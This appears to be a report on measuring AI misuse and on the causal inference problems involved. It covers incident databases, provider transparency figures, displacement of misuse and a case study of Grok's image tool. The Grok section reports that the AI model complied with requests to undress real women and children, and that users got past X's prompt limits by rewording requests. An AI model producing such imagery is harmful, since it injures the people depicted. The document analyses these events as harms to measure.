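In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and Cruise paused its operations. Its reported collisions in California fell from between 6 and 8 a month to near zero. But when Abraham and colleagues compared the six months before and after the suspension in the media-based database, they found a rise of 0.37 standard deviations, which they attribute to a surge of news coverage.

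A standard deviation is about 0.87 incidents a month, so the rise amounts to roughly two extra incidents in six months, which is far from statistically significant. The comparison is also between Cruise's collisions and incidents involving every company, so competitors' cars may have caused the extra ones. Still, an analyst who had only the database would have found no sign that the suspension worked, even though it eliminated nearly all of Cruise's collisions.

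Those collisions disappeared because the cars were no longer driving, which shows why a count also needs a denominator. True harm is the amount of exposure, E, such as miles driven or conversations held, multiplied by the harm per unit of exposure, r. The recorded count is therefore

C = d × r × E.

Cruise's suspension reduced E but gave no information about r, the danger per mile. Abraham and colleagues calculated 1.67 database incidents per million autonomous miles from December 2020 to November 2024, using mileage that companies had to report to California. Over that period, monthly incidents stayed roughly flat and the rate per mile drifted down, though the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The rate is approximate because some incidents happened outside California.

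One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and the company suspended testing within nine days. The study lists the crash and the suspension as separate events and estimates a change of −0.68 standard deviations for each. The estimates are identical because both events occurred in the same month, so both comparisons use the same months before and after. The study labels both changes "mitigation", which literally means that the fatal crash reduced risk.

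Abraham and colleagues explain that the suspension followed the crash so quickly that the months afterward reflect both events. That is plausible, but the data can't separate the effect of the suspension from the effect of the crash on other companies or on journalists. None of the 17 events they examined, which included fatal crashes, new regulations and deployments, had a statistically significant effect, and only six changed the count in the direction they had expected.

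### Deepfakes and TikTok's policy

No mandatory reports exist for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues instead adjusted the database's count of 296 deepfake incidents, from March 2017 to September 2025, for tool availability and public attention. They measured availability by the stars users had given eight deepfake projects on GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake". A model predicted the number of incidents each month from these two measures and a time trend. "Excess risk" is the logarithm of the observed number divided by the predicted number.

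An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 percent more incidents, but this estimate is also too imprecise to rule out no relationship (p = 0.12). Adjusting for searches may also remove some real harm, because a shocking deepfake causes people to search for the term. GitHub stars are a rough denominator too. The database recorded its highest rate of incidents, 13.2 a month, between February and September 2025, but the adjusted risk was close to average because stars had also increased. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky relative to the number of tools or the denominator had grown too fast.

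They then compared excess risk before and after various measures, using three months on each side for single measures and six months for groups of measures.

| Measure | Date | Change in standard deviations | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| Group of early laws and platform bans | January 2020 | +1.00 | 0.007 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
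| Group of standards and the proposed EU AI Act | January 2022 | +1.12 | 0.007 |
| Group of international governance measures | October 2023 | +0.26 | 0.377 |
| Group of platform labelling rules | March 2024 | −0.16 | 0.378 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

The apparent success of TikTok's policy rests on very few incidents. The database averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time, so three months would contain less than one on average, and a single incident more or less could greatly change the result. The calculation also depends on how the researchers treated months without incidents, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the same study's more detailed timeline, a low-risk period labelled "COVID-era suppression" begins in July 2020, a month before TikTok acted. The incidents also came from all platforms, so a fall may have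 had nothing to do with TikTok.

The increases are also hard to interpret. Excess risk was unusually low before Facebook's contest (−1.42) and before the 2022 group (−1.29), so regression to the mean probably accounts for part of both increases. The periods after the contest and after the early bans overlap, so those two estimates partly reflect the same incidents.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody assigned these measures at random and that other events may have influenced the results, which they call "descriptive evidence of whether risk trajectories shifted". But elsewhere they write that early platform-level governance "reduced risk significantly" and, citing TikTok, that intervention at this level "did work". They conclude that measures can suppress risk if they reach the platforms, whereas international frameworks cannot reach anonymous users. This may be true, since a platform,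 unlike an international declaration, can remove a video, but a comparison based on so few incidents adds very little support.

### Account bans

AI providers have much larger counts than the incident databases, but the counts they publish mostly cover what the companies found or did. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists how many accounts the company banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned in the first half of 2026. Earlier editions give these figures for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025.

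| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 percent |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 percent |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 percent |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 percent |

Ban counts measure enforcement, and Anthropic doesn't provide a denominator for them, such as the total number of accounts. The nearly eightfold increase in bans in early 2026 could reflect more users, more misuse, more detection or stricter enforcement. The larger share of successful appeals suggests that enforcement changed, since stricter enforcement tends to ban more innocent users, though reviewers may also have become more lenient.

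The stated grounds for a ban have also widened. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans for violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, it also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on which regions may use its services. Someone who uses Claude from an unsupported country may be doing nothing harmful. But the new wording already applied to the figures for late 2025, so it does not explain the much larger jump that followed.

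Dividing bans by the number of accounts would remove the effect of user growth, but not that of better detection.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

The number of reports a company sends to the CyberTipline measures detection, because it depends on what the company scans and how it counts, though the reports can concern real and very serious harm. In a letter that Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office published, OpenAI described scanning uploads to its image tools and said it sent 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024. For the first half of 2025, OpenAI gave figures of 75,027 reports and 74,559 pieces of content. Reports rose 79-fold, but pieces of content rose only 23-fold. Both figures for the first half of 2026 are about 70 percent higher than a year earlier.

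OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or file, and its total includes follow-up reports on particularly serious cases. None of these publications gives the number of users or uploads needed to turn the counts into rates.

Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. The earlier edition mentions only hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The later one adds classifiers, which can recognise new material. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic gives 15,079 reports and breaks them down by method: 12,614 from hash matching, 2,018 from a classifier for new images and 193 for other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming. (These add up to 14,825.)

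This breakdown shows that the new classifier found only a small share of the 2026 total, so most of the growth probably came from more uploads, more misuse or wider use of hash matching. But Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, so even the size of the increase is uncertain.

### When detection effort looks like misuse

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's (NCMEC) CyberTipline received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The New York Times reported that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn (2026) recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon, and that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material.

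Amazon had been scanning the data it used to train its models for known abuse images. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set, so Amazon appeared to have a product that generated abuse images on a huge scale. Amazon also said that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". In the formula, much of the increase came from d and F.

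For all of 2025, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI, 1.1 million of them from Amazon. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the rest. More than 7,000 involved users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material, 30,000 involved attempts to generate it from images and text prompts, and 145,000 involved people who used AI tools to alter abuse files. Another 133,000 contained too little information to tell how anyone had used AI. The 1.5 million total is therefore nearly meaningless as a measure of misuse. The smaller categories are more informative, but they still count only what companies detected and reported.

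A new law can also increase reports of harm without an increase in harm itself. The REPORT Act of 2024 required online platforms to report suspected child sex trafficking. Platforms filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase directly to the law. An analyst who judged the law by the number of reports would conclude that it had increased trafficking twelvefold.

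### Enforcement reports and case studies

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on content moderation. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the figures for moderation on OpenAI's own initiative count actions, so removing an item and closing the user's account counts as two. OpenAI also records warnings under the heading for suspensions. The figures therefore measure enforcement, and the letter gives no denominator. It cautions that changes to products, policies or methods, which would include a new restriction, can alter the figures over time.

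User complaints are a somewhat closer measure of harm, because they don't depend on the provider's own scanning. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that several people may complain about the same incident, and OpenAI finds on review that some reported content breaks no rule. Publicity can also increase complaints even when misuse hasn't risen.

Threat reports, which describe operations that providers have disrupted, give more detail about harm but cover only selected investigations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) covers two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Two cases show something about how such campaigns work, but not how common they are or whether they are increasing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform, so a single provider may see only part of it.

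Chance and outside help also affect which cases a provider finds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp started the company's investigation of a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. Without that lead, the group might have kept using ChatGPT without appearing in any of OpenAI's figures.

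## Misuse that moves or adapts

Fraudsters banned by one provider may switch to a rival's model, or they may return with new accounts and a different kind of scam. Moving to another place, product or provider is called displacement, while changing the form of the harm on the same service is called adaptation. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, make a similar distinction for hate organisations that Facebook has removed, which may return under new accounts with different language and behaviour or reach their followers through other media.

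With displacement, a provider's records correctly show that misuse fell on its own service, but they omit the misuse that moved elsewhere. Adaptation can make the records overstate the fall on the provider's own service. Suppose a service has 1,000 cases of misuse a month and the provider finds and records half of them, or 500. After a restriction, 200 cases stop, 400 continue as before, and 400 take a new form that the provider finds only 10 percent of the time. The provider now records 200 of the continuing cases and 40 of the new ones, for a total of 240. Recorded misuse has fallen by 52 percent, but actual misuse has fallen by only 20 percent.

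Displacement and adaptation can both violate the assumption of no interference, that restricting one unit does not affect the outcomes of others. The units are places or services in the case of displacement, and kinds of use within one service in the case of adaptation. If blocking one kind of request leads people to make another kind, an analyst who uses the second kind as a comparison group will misjudge the block's effect, because the block changed both groups.

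### A comparison service that receives the misuse

Suppose services A and B each have 1,000 cases of misuse a month, and nothing else is changing. A restricts a feature, and its misuse halves to 500. Of the 500 cases that leave A, half stop altogether and half move to B, which now has 1,250. Difference-in-differences gives

(500 − 1,000) − (1,250 − 1,000) = −750.

The restriction cuts misuse on A from 1,000 to 500, but misuse on B rises from 1,000 to 1,250, so the total falls by only 250. Subtracting B's change from A's gives an estimated reduction of 750, which is one and a half times the true effect on A and three times the total effect. Using logarithms doesn't remove the error. Misuse halves on A and grows by 25 percent on B, so the estimated reduction is 1 − 0.5/1.25 = 60 percent instead of 50.

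Using more comparison services helps with only part of the problem. If the 250 displaced cases spread evenly over ten services of the same size, each gains 25 and the estimate is −525, which is close to the effect on A but more than twice the total effect. A comparison service that received no displaced users would give exactly −500, but this would not show that half of those 500 cases had moved to other services. To find the total effect, the analyst has to work out where the misuse went and estimate the change there too, preferably against a third service that the restriction did not affect.

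*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that a spillover onto the comparison group biases the estimate in the opposite direction to the spillover. American Empowerment Zones, which gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods, may be an example. One study compared the zones with distant areas whose applications had failed, and found significant reductions in poverty. Another compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone, and found no significant effect. Butts points out that the results are compatible if the zones also helped their neighbours.

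Butts's remedy is to treat nearby unrestricted units as a separate group, where "near" can refer to economic or social ties as well as geography. The analyst must decide how far the effect could reach, because too short a distance leaves some of the bias and too long a distance leaves few units for comparison. For online misuse, the number of users two services share might be a sensible measure of distance.

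Spillovers can bias synthetic control more than difference-in-differences because synthetic control may put most of the weight on a few units. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) adds that the method may give more weight to the units that receive the largest spillovers, if the ties that make two units move together also carry the effect from one to the other. Dropping those units can leave a synthetic control that matches the treated unit poorly. In a study of German reunification, Austria made up 42 percent of the synthetic West Germany, and reunification probably affected Austria too.

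Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, keep such units and correct for the contamination. They also build a synthetic control for each affected unit. Suppose A's synthetic control gives B a weight of 0.4, B's gives A a weight of 0.2, and both otherwise match perfectly using unaffected services. The two estimates are

A: −500 − 0.4 × 250 = −600

B: 250 − 0.2 × (−500) = 350.

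The analyst knows the weights, so solving these two equations for their two unknowns recovers −500 and 250. The method requires that every affected unit has a good match and that the analyst knows in advance which units are affected. It also becomes unstable when affected units have large weights in one another's matches.

### Borders and variants

Residents of a region that has closed its restaurants can drive to an open region and infect people there. But the closure may also protect the open region, because fewer of the visitors are infectious. Suppose a closure reduces weekly cases from 1,000 to 700 where it applies and from 1,000 to 900 next door. Comparing the two regions then gives an estimated effect of −200 cases, although the closure prevented 300 cases in its own region and 400 in total. The Wuhan lockdown probably protected the cities it was compared with in this way.

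In an epidemic, the two spillovers can partly offset each other, and the analyst may not know which is larger. With AI misuse, harm seems more likely to increase at the comparison service, though banning a group that works across several services could reduce harm on all of them.

A virus adapts only through mutation and selection, as variants that spread more easily or escape existing immunity gradually replace the others. People who misuse an AI service can read the announcement of a restriction, change what they do the same day or even before it takes effect, and tell others what they have learned. The effect of a restriction on misuse may therefore fade quickly, and an estimate from its first two weeks is a poor guide to its effect six months later.

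### Deepfake forums after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for displacement among websites where people share sexual deepfakes. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act prohibits publishing intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, which made its enactment almost certain. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down. The site blamed the loss of a "critical service provider", and nobody has confirmed a link with the Act.

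The researchers treated the vote and the closure as one intervention and studied three other sites: the anonymous message board 4chan and two unnamed adult sites. They counted weekly posts in the subforums where people share or request deepfakes, from November 2024 to September 2025. On the two adult sites, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months. They built each synthetic control from other adult subforums on the same site. To judge significance, they repeated the analysis for each comparison subforum as if it were the affected one, and checked how unusual the real result was against those results.

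| Site and category | Outcome | Average weekly gap from synthetic control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
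| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that activity stayed at or above the synthetic control on every site. That is true of six of the seven outcomes. The exception, celebrity posts on Website B, was below the control, but the difference is not statistically significant. The 4chan result is weaker than its size suggests, because a comparison of ten boards cannot produce a p-value below 0.100. The board is at least relevant, since 86 percent of a sample of 1,000 thread-opening posts there requested sexual deepfakes.

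The researchers conclude that the pressure mostly moved activity between sites instead of suppressing it.

### Other explanations for the rise

The law could have deterred some people while the closure sent others to new sites, and the study can estimate only the combined effect. Other events happened around the same dates. British rules required websites to assess their illegal content by 16 March, and an incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so some people may have delayed their requests. The study also ended before the Act was fully in force, since platforms' duty to remove images on request began only on 19 May 2026 (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026, *It Takes a Forum*).

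On Website A, activity began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April, before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with 16 March as the starting date and found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. They suggest that users anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. Either is possible, but the closure in May is unlikely to have caused a rise that began in March.

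The rise on Website A is also too large for migration to explain easily. The researchers cite a count of 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes. That averages about 134 posts a week over the site's seven years, and Website A alone gained more than five times as many posts a week. Its 111 extra contributors a week total about 2,560 over the 23 weeks, more than MrDeepfakes had in all. Website A's total may count some people more than once, MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, and people who had only watched may have started to post. Even so, most of the increase probably had another source.

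The most obvious other explanation is that image generators were improving. Better generators would increase posts in an AI subforum but not in one for vintage photographs, so a synthetic control made from ordinary subforums would miss any acceleration they caused. The significance tests don't resolve this, because they detect unusual activity in the AI subforums but not its cause. On Website B, only the "AI-generated" category grew significantly, and that label is not limited to images of real people. If MrDeepfakes users had arrived in large numbers, we would also expect more posts under "Fakes" or "Celebrities".

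Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that users of Website B may also have adapted by starting to avoid those two labels, in which case some of the new "AI-generated" posts are the same kind of material under a different label. Because posts can carry several labels, subtracting the 65 missing celebrity posts from the 103 extra AI posts would not show how much of the increase is new material.

If better generators were driving growth, the law and the closure could even have reduced deepfakes. For example, if better generators alone would have added 1,000 posts a week on Website A, the observed gap of 737 would mean that the two events prevented 263 posts a week.

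The comparison subforums may also have been affected. If people from MrDeepfakes posted in them too, the synthetic control was too high and the study understated displacement. The control was too low if existing members stopped posting there and posted deepfakes instead. The Act also covers real intimate images, so it may have deterred some posts in the comparison subforums, which would make deepfake posts exceed the synthetic control even if nobody posted more deepfakes.

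Displacement is still plausible, because it has happened in this market before. Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, which had over 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018, and many members moved to MrDeepfakes (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). Medeiros and colleagues report a possible later case, in which mentions of deepfake tools and related resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, after a large site hosting image models removed models depicting real people in May. But their data begin in June, so they can't compare the rise with the level of mentions before the removal.

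The study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro shows convincingly that deepfake posting did not collapse on these three sites. Its evidence that the law and the closure caused the increase is much weaker. It also cannot give a total, because it did not track former MrDeepfakes users.

### What happened after other bans

Removing people from a platform can clearly reduce harm there. Thomas and Wahedi, who worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. The dates depended on when investigators gathered enough evidence, not on what the audience was doing. Afterwards, audience members saw about 10 percent less hateful content, a drop of nearly half a piece per day against an average of 4.9. The organisations' most engaged followers at first saw and produced more hate, but this reversed within two months.

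Like the study of Facebook's automatic deletions, this one relied on the company's own classifier to measure the outcome, but a separate measure based on slurs and ideological phrases gave similar results. The study did not cover other platforms, where the same people may have found more hate.

Reddit's closure of several hateful forums in 2015 affected members who stayed on the site differently from those who left. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, in *You can't stay here*, examined more than 100 million Reddit posts and comments and found that members who stayed became less active and less toxic. Others moved to Voat, a site with laxer rules, and became more toxic there.

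Reddit later restricted r/The_Donald and banned r/Incels, and both communities moved to their own websites. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared the 120 days before and after each move. Daily posts fell by 55 percent of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73 percent for r/Incels. However, among the r/The_Donald community's posts that mentioned its favourite targets, the toxic share rose by about 42 percent. If the same rise applied to all of the community's posts, the number of toxic ones would still have fallen by about 36 percent (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). These figures leave out members who went elsewhere.

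The best measurement of displacement comes from Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) followed people from one site to another, using panels whose members had agreed to let a company track their internet use. They compared Parler users with similar people who used other fringe networks.

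| Change in the chance of visiting on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |

The net change across all fringe networks was small and not statistically significant. The comparison group used the same networks that Parler's users joined, so their arrival may have affected it too. If the newcomers made those networks livelier and the comparison group visited more often, the study understated how much Parler users increased their activity there.

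Bans on individual influencers seem to have done better. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, studied 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing them with others whom platforms banned later. A year after a ban, Google searches for the person were 63 percent lower than they would otherwise have been (95 percent confidence interval 46 to 75), and views of the person's Wikipedia page were 43 percent lower (24 to 57). Both measures cover interest from anywhere on the web, so moving to another platform would not by itself lower either.

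Attention jumped in the month before a ban because the scandal that led to the ban also made news. The researchers argue that such a scandal could only increase later attention, so a ban reduces attention by at least as much as they estimate. That is probably right for the first few months, but an influencer who loses a job or sponsors over a scandal could get less attention a year later even without a ban. Search counts also exclude devoted followers who go straight to the influencer's new site.

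Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that bans are best at reducing attention from people who come across an influencer by chance, whereas Parler's users went there deliberately. The Facebook results fit this explanation, since the least engaged followers saw less hate from the start and the most engaged ones initially looked for more.

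## A worked case, the limits on Grok's image tool in January 2026

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had months of weekly post counts from before the law, and other subforums to compare with the ones they studied. Outsiders have neither for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People used Grok's image tool to undress women and children in photographs, and in January 2026 the company restricted the tool on the social network X twice within a week. Several groups measured the abuse, but at different times and in different ways.

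### From launch to block

By 29 December 2025, X users could edit any image on the network through Grok with one click. They could also reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok's public account to alter it, and the account would post the result in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the tool's surge in popularity to 29 December. The largest increase seems to have come two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it.

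The Guardian, citing the analysis firm Peryton Intelligence, reported that requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January. This must be a partial count of image requests, because Grok posted an average of about 490,000 images a day from 31 December to 8 January. It presumably covers requests with particular wording, or a sample. Misuse as a whole may therefore have peaked on a different day.

The company may have begun to tighten the tool before it announced any restriction. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what engineers were doing. But Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026), published on 6 January, found that X appeared to be limiting some prompts and that users were evading the limits by rewording their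 requests.

On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok to paying subscribers. (Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January, probably because of time zones.) On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. According to Euronews (2026), X announced on 14 January that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

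### The missing daily series

To judge either restriction, an analyst would want a daily count of sexualised images from mid-December to at least the end of January. Conger and colleagues charted Grok's images per day using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, but the chart counts images of every kind. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) gives a daily rate of abuse, but it starts on 19 February, five weeks after the second restriction. Peryton must have counted requests by day to identify a peak. If its counts continue past 14 January, they could be the best outside evidence, provided users didn't switch to wording that Peryton's method misses.

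The counts from early January can't be treated as a series, because they measure different things. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, found that Grok was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). CIR's *Grok’d* used a keyword search and found 1,641 requests for images, rather than images posted, in a single hour on 7 January. The difference may be due entirely to method, so the figures don't establish that abuse fell by three quarters in a day or two, before any announced restriction.

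### What each group counted

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, provides the earliest large sample. AI Forensics' follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), adds two later measurements. The table also includes Oh's estimate of the sexualised share, as reported by TechSpot.

| Source | Period | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
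| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 images posted by Grok on X | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53 percent of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 of 4.6 million images posted by Grok on X | A photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation or in revealing clothing, or sexual fluids | 65 percent of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | 525,000 images posted by Grok on X | Sexualised imagery of women | At least 41 percent of images |
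| Oh, in TechSpot | 5–6 Jan | Images posted by Grok on X over 24 hours | Sexualised images | 85 percent of images |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Images posted by Grok on X, number not stated | A person in minimal attire | Below 10 percent of images |
| AI Forensics | 19 Jan | 2,000 conversations with Grok | Nudity or sexual activity | "Overwhelming majority" |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | 50,041 conversations on X in which Grok made an image | An explicit request for a sexualised image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 3 percent of conversations |

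Three of these estimates cover the first week or so of January, yet they range from 41 to 85 percent. Sampling error explains almost none of this gap. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 65 percent comes from 20,000 randomly chosen images, so its margin of error is less than one percentage point. Most of the gap must come from the definitions and the software that applied them. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and describe their estimate as conservative, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted images of men and children, and included anyone in swimwear.

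The 2,000 conversations of 19 January seem to come from Grok Imagine, the image generator on Grok's own website and app, which the restrictions on X did not cover. Euronews presented them as evidence that people were still making explicit images despite the new restrictions. That is true of Grok as a whole, but the conversations may not show what happened on X. AI Forensics also doesn't explain how it chose them. If it looked where explicit material was likely to be, finding it in a large majority of them would be unsurprising and would be weak evidence about typical use.

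Fontana and colleagues used the strictest definition. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok, of which 51,477 contained an image Grok had made. A model that processes both text and images flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. One of their annotators checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the conversations with images that they could analyse. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

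The images in another 1,436 conversations were no longer available, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. If all of those had been abusive, the rate would be 5.8 percent. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. Without them, the rate based on confirmed cases would be about 2.4 percent.

### Why 65 percent and 3 percent cannot be subtracted

The 65 percent figure includes images that the 3 percent figure would exclude, such as an invented woman in a bikini or a user's own beach photo, so the difference between them does not measure how much the restrictions reduced abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine prompts or original photographs, so it could not tell how many of its images showed real people without their consent.

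If one in 20 of its sexualised images had met Fontana and colleagues' definition, the comparable rate in early January would have been 3.25 percent, and the restrictions would have coincided with almost no change. If nine in ten had met it, the comparable rate would have been 58.5 percent, and the rate would then have fallen by 95 percent. The true proportion was probably not small. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post. But those figures include people who were only asking Grok a question, so the proportion can't be calculated from them.

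The figures also have different denominators, since one is a share of images and the other a share of conversations, which can each contain several images. Neither figure measures the amount of abuse after the restrictions. If a paywall cut both abusive and harmless images by 90 percent, the abusive share of images would stay the same.

Around New Year, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's sample asked for an image. In February and March, only 2.5 percent of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected contained an image. The first figure counts requests and the second counts finished images, which a non-subscriber's request would no longer have produced. Still, the gap suggests that image-making had become a much smaller part of what Grok did on X. Fontana and colleagues don't claim to have measured the restrictions' effect, and they write that without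 a comparable earlier period they cannot tell whether abuse had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### The fall in mid-January

AI Forensics made the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In both periods, it measured the share of images from the same X account that showed people in minimal attire. That share fell from about half around New Year to below 10 percent by 13–14 January, which AI Forensics takes as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

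The timing is evidence against the announced block as the main cause of the fall. The share was already low when X announced the block on 14 January (AI Forensics gives the 15th). The block could explain the fall only if X had switched it on, at least partly, before announcing it, which is possible given the signs of earlier tightening.

The paywall could have produced the fall simply by changing who used the tool. According to AI Forensics, verified users accounted for 22 percent of image generations before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose that 10 percent of verified users' images had always shown people in minimal attire, compared with 65 percent of everyone else's. The overall share before the paywall would have been

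0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 65 ≈ 53 percent,

which matches Bouchaud's figure. Once only verified users remained, it would have dropped to 10 percent without any of them changing their behaviour. If the two groups had instead made such images equally often, the paywall would not have changed the share at all, and something else must have caused the fall. AI Forensics could check this by comparing verified and unverified users within its New Year sample.

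Fading novelty could also explain the decline. If Peryton's count is a fair guide, requests peaked a week before the paywall. Even with no restriction, requests that fell by 10 percent a day from 2 January would have dropped by just over half by 9 January and by 72 percent by 14 January. The share of sexualised images could also fall if people tired of the bikini joke and went back to other edits.

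Publicity makes the trend harder to predict. More people learned from news coverage what the tool could do, and X's head of product said on 6 January that the network had just had its highest engagement ever. The coverage also led Musk to warn on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Some users may have stopped for fear of losing their accounts, while others arrived out of curiosity. The publicity also helped bring about the restrictions, so their timing depended on the harm.

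### Paying and free accounts

The paywall applied only to free accounts, so an analyst could use paying accounts to estimate how much misuse would have fallen without it. This would need daily counts of sexualised images for each account, from before the surge until at least 13 January, using the same definition of a sexualised image throughout. Each account should stay in its 8 January group, free or paying, because some free users will have subscribed because of the paywall.

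Suppose free accounts made 780 sexualised images a day and paying accounts made 220, and that fading interest alone would have halved both. After the paywall, free accounts still make 40 images through gaps in it, and former free users who have subscribed make another 50. Grouping accounts by their original status, images from free accounts fall from 780 to 90 and images from paying accounts fall from 220 to 110. The estimated reduction is

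1 − (90/780) / (110/220) = 77 percent,

which is correct for the free accounts. An analyst who grouped accounts by their current status would move the 50 images to the paying group and estimate a reduction of 93 percent.

The paywall had gaps of this kind, and 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* describes it as "pretty leaky". As with VPNs during Italy's block of ChatGPT, leaks would bias only an estimate of what a strict paywall could achieve. A more serious problem is that interest may have faded at different speeds among free and paying users. If free accounts mostly belonged to people following a fad and paying accounts to committed users, misuse by free accounts would have dropped faster even without the paywall, and the comparison would overstate the paywall's effect. Daily counts from 2 to 8 January would show whether the two groups had already begun to diverge, although a week is a short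 time to establish a trend.

This comparison provides little evidence about the block's effect. By 14 January most free accounts had already lost the tool, so their activity doesn't indicate what would have happened to paying users without the block.

### X and the standalone app

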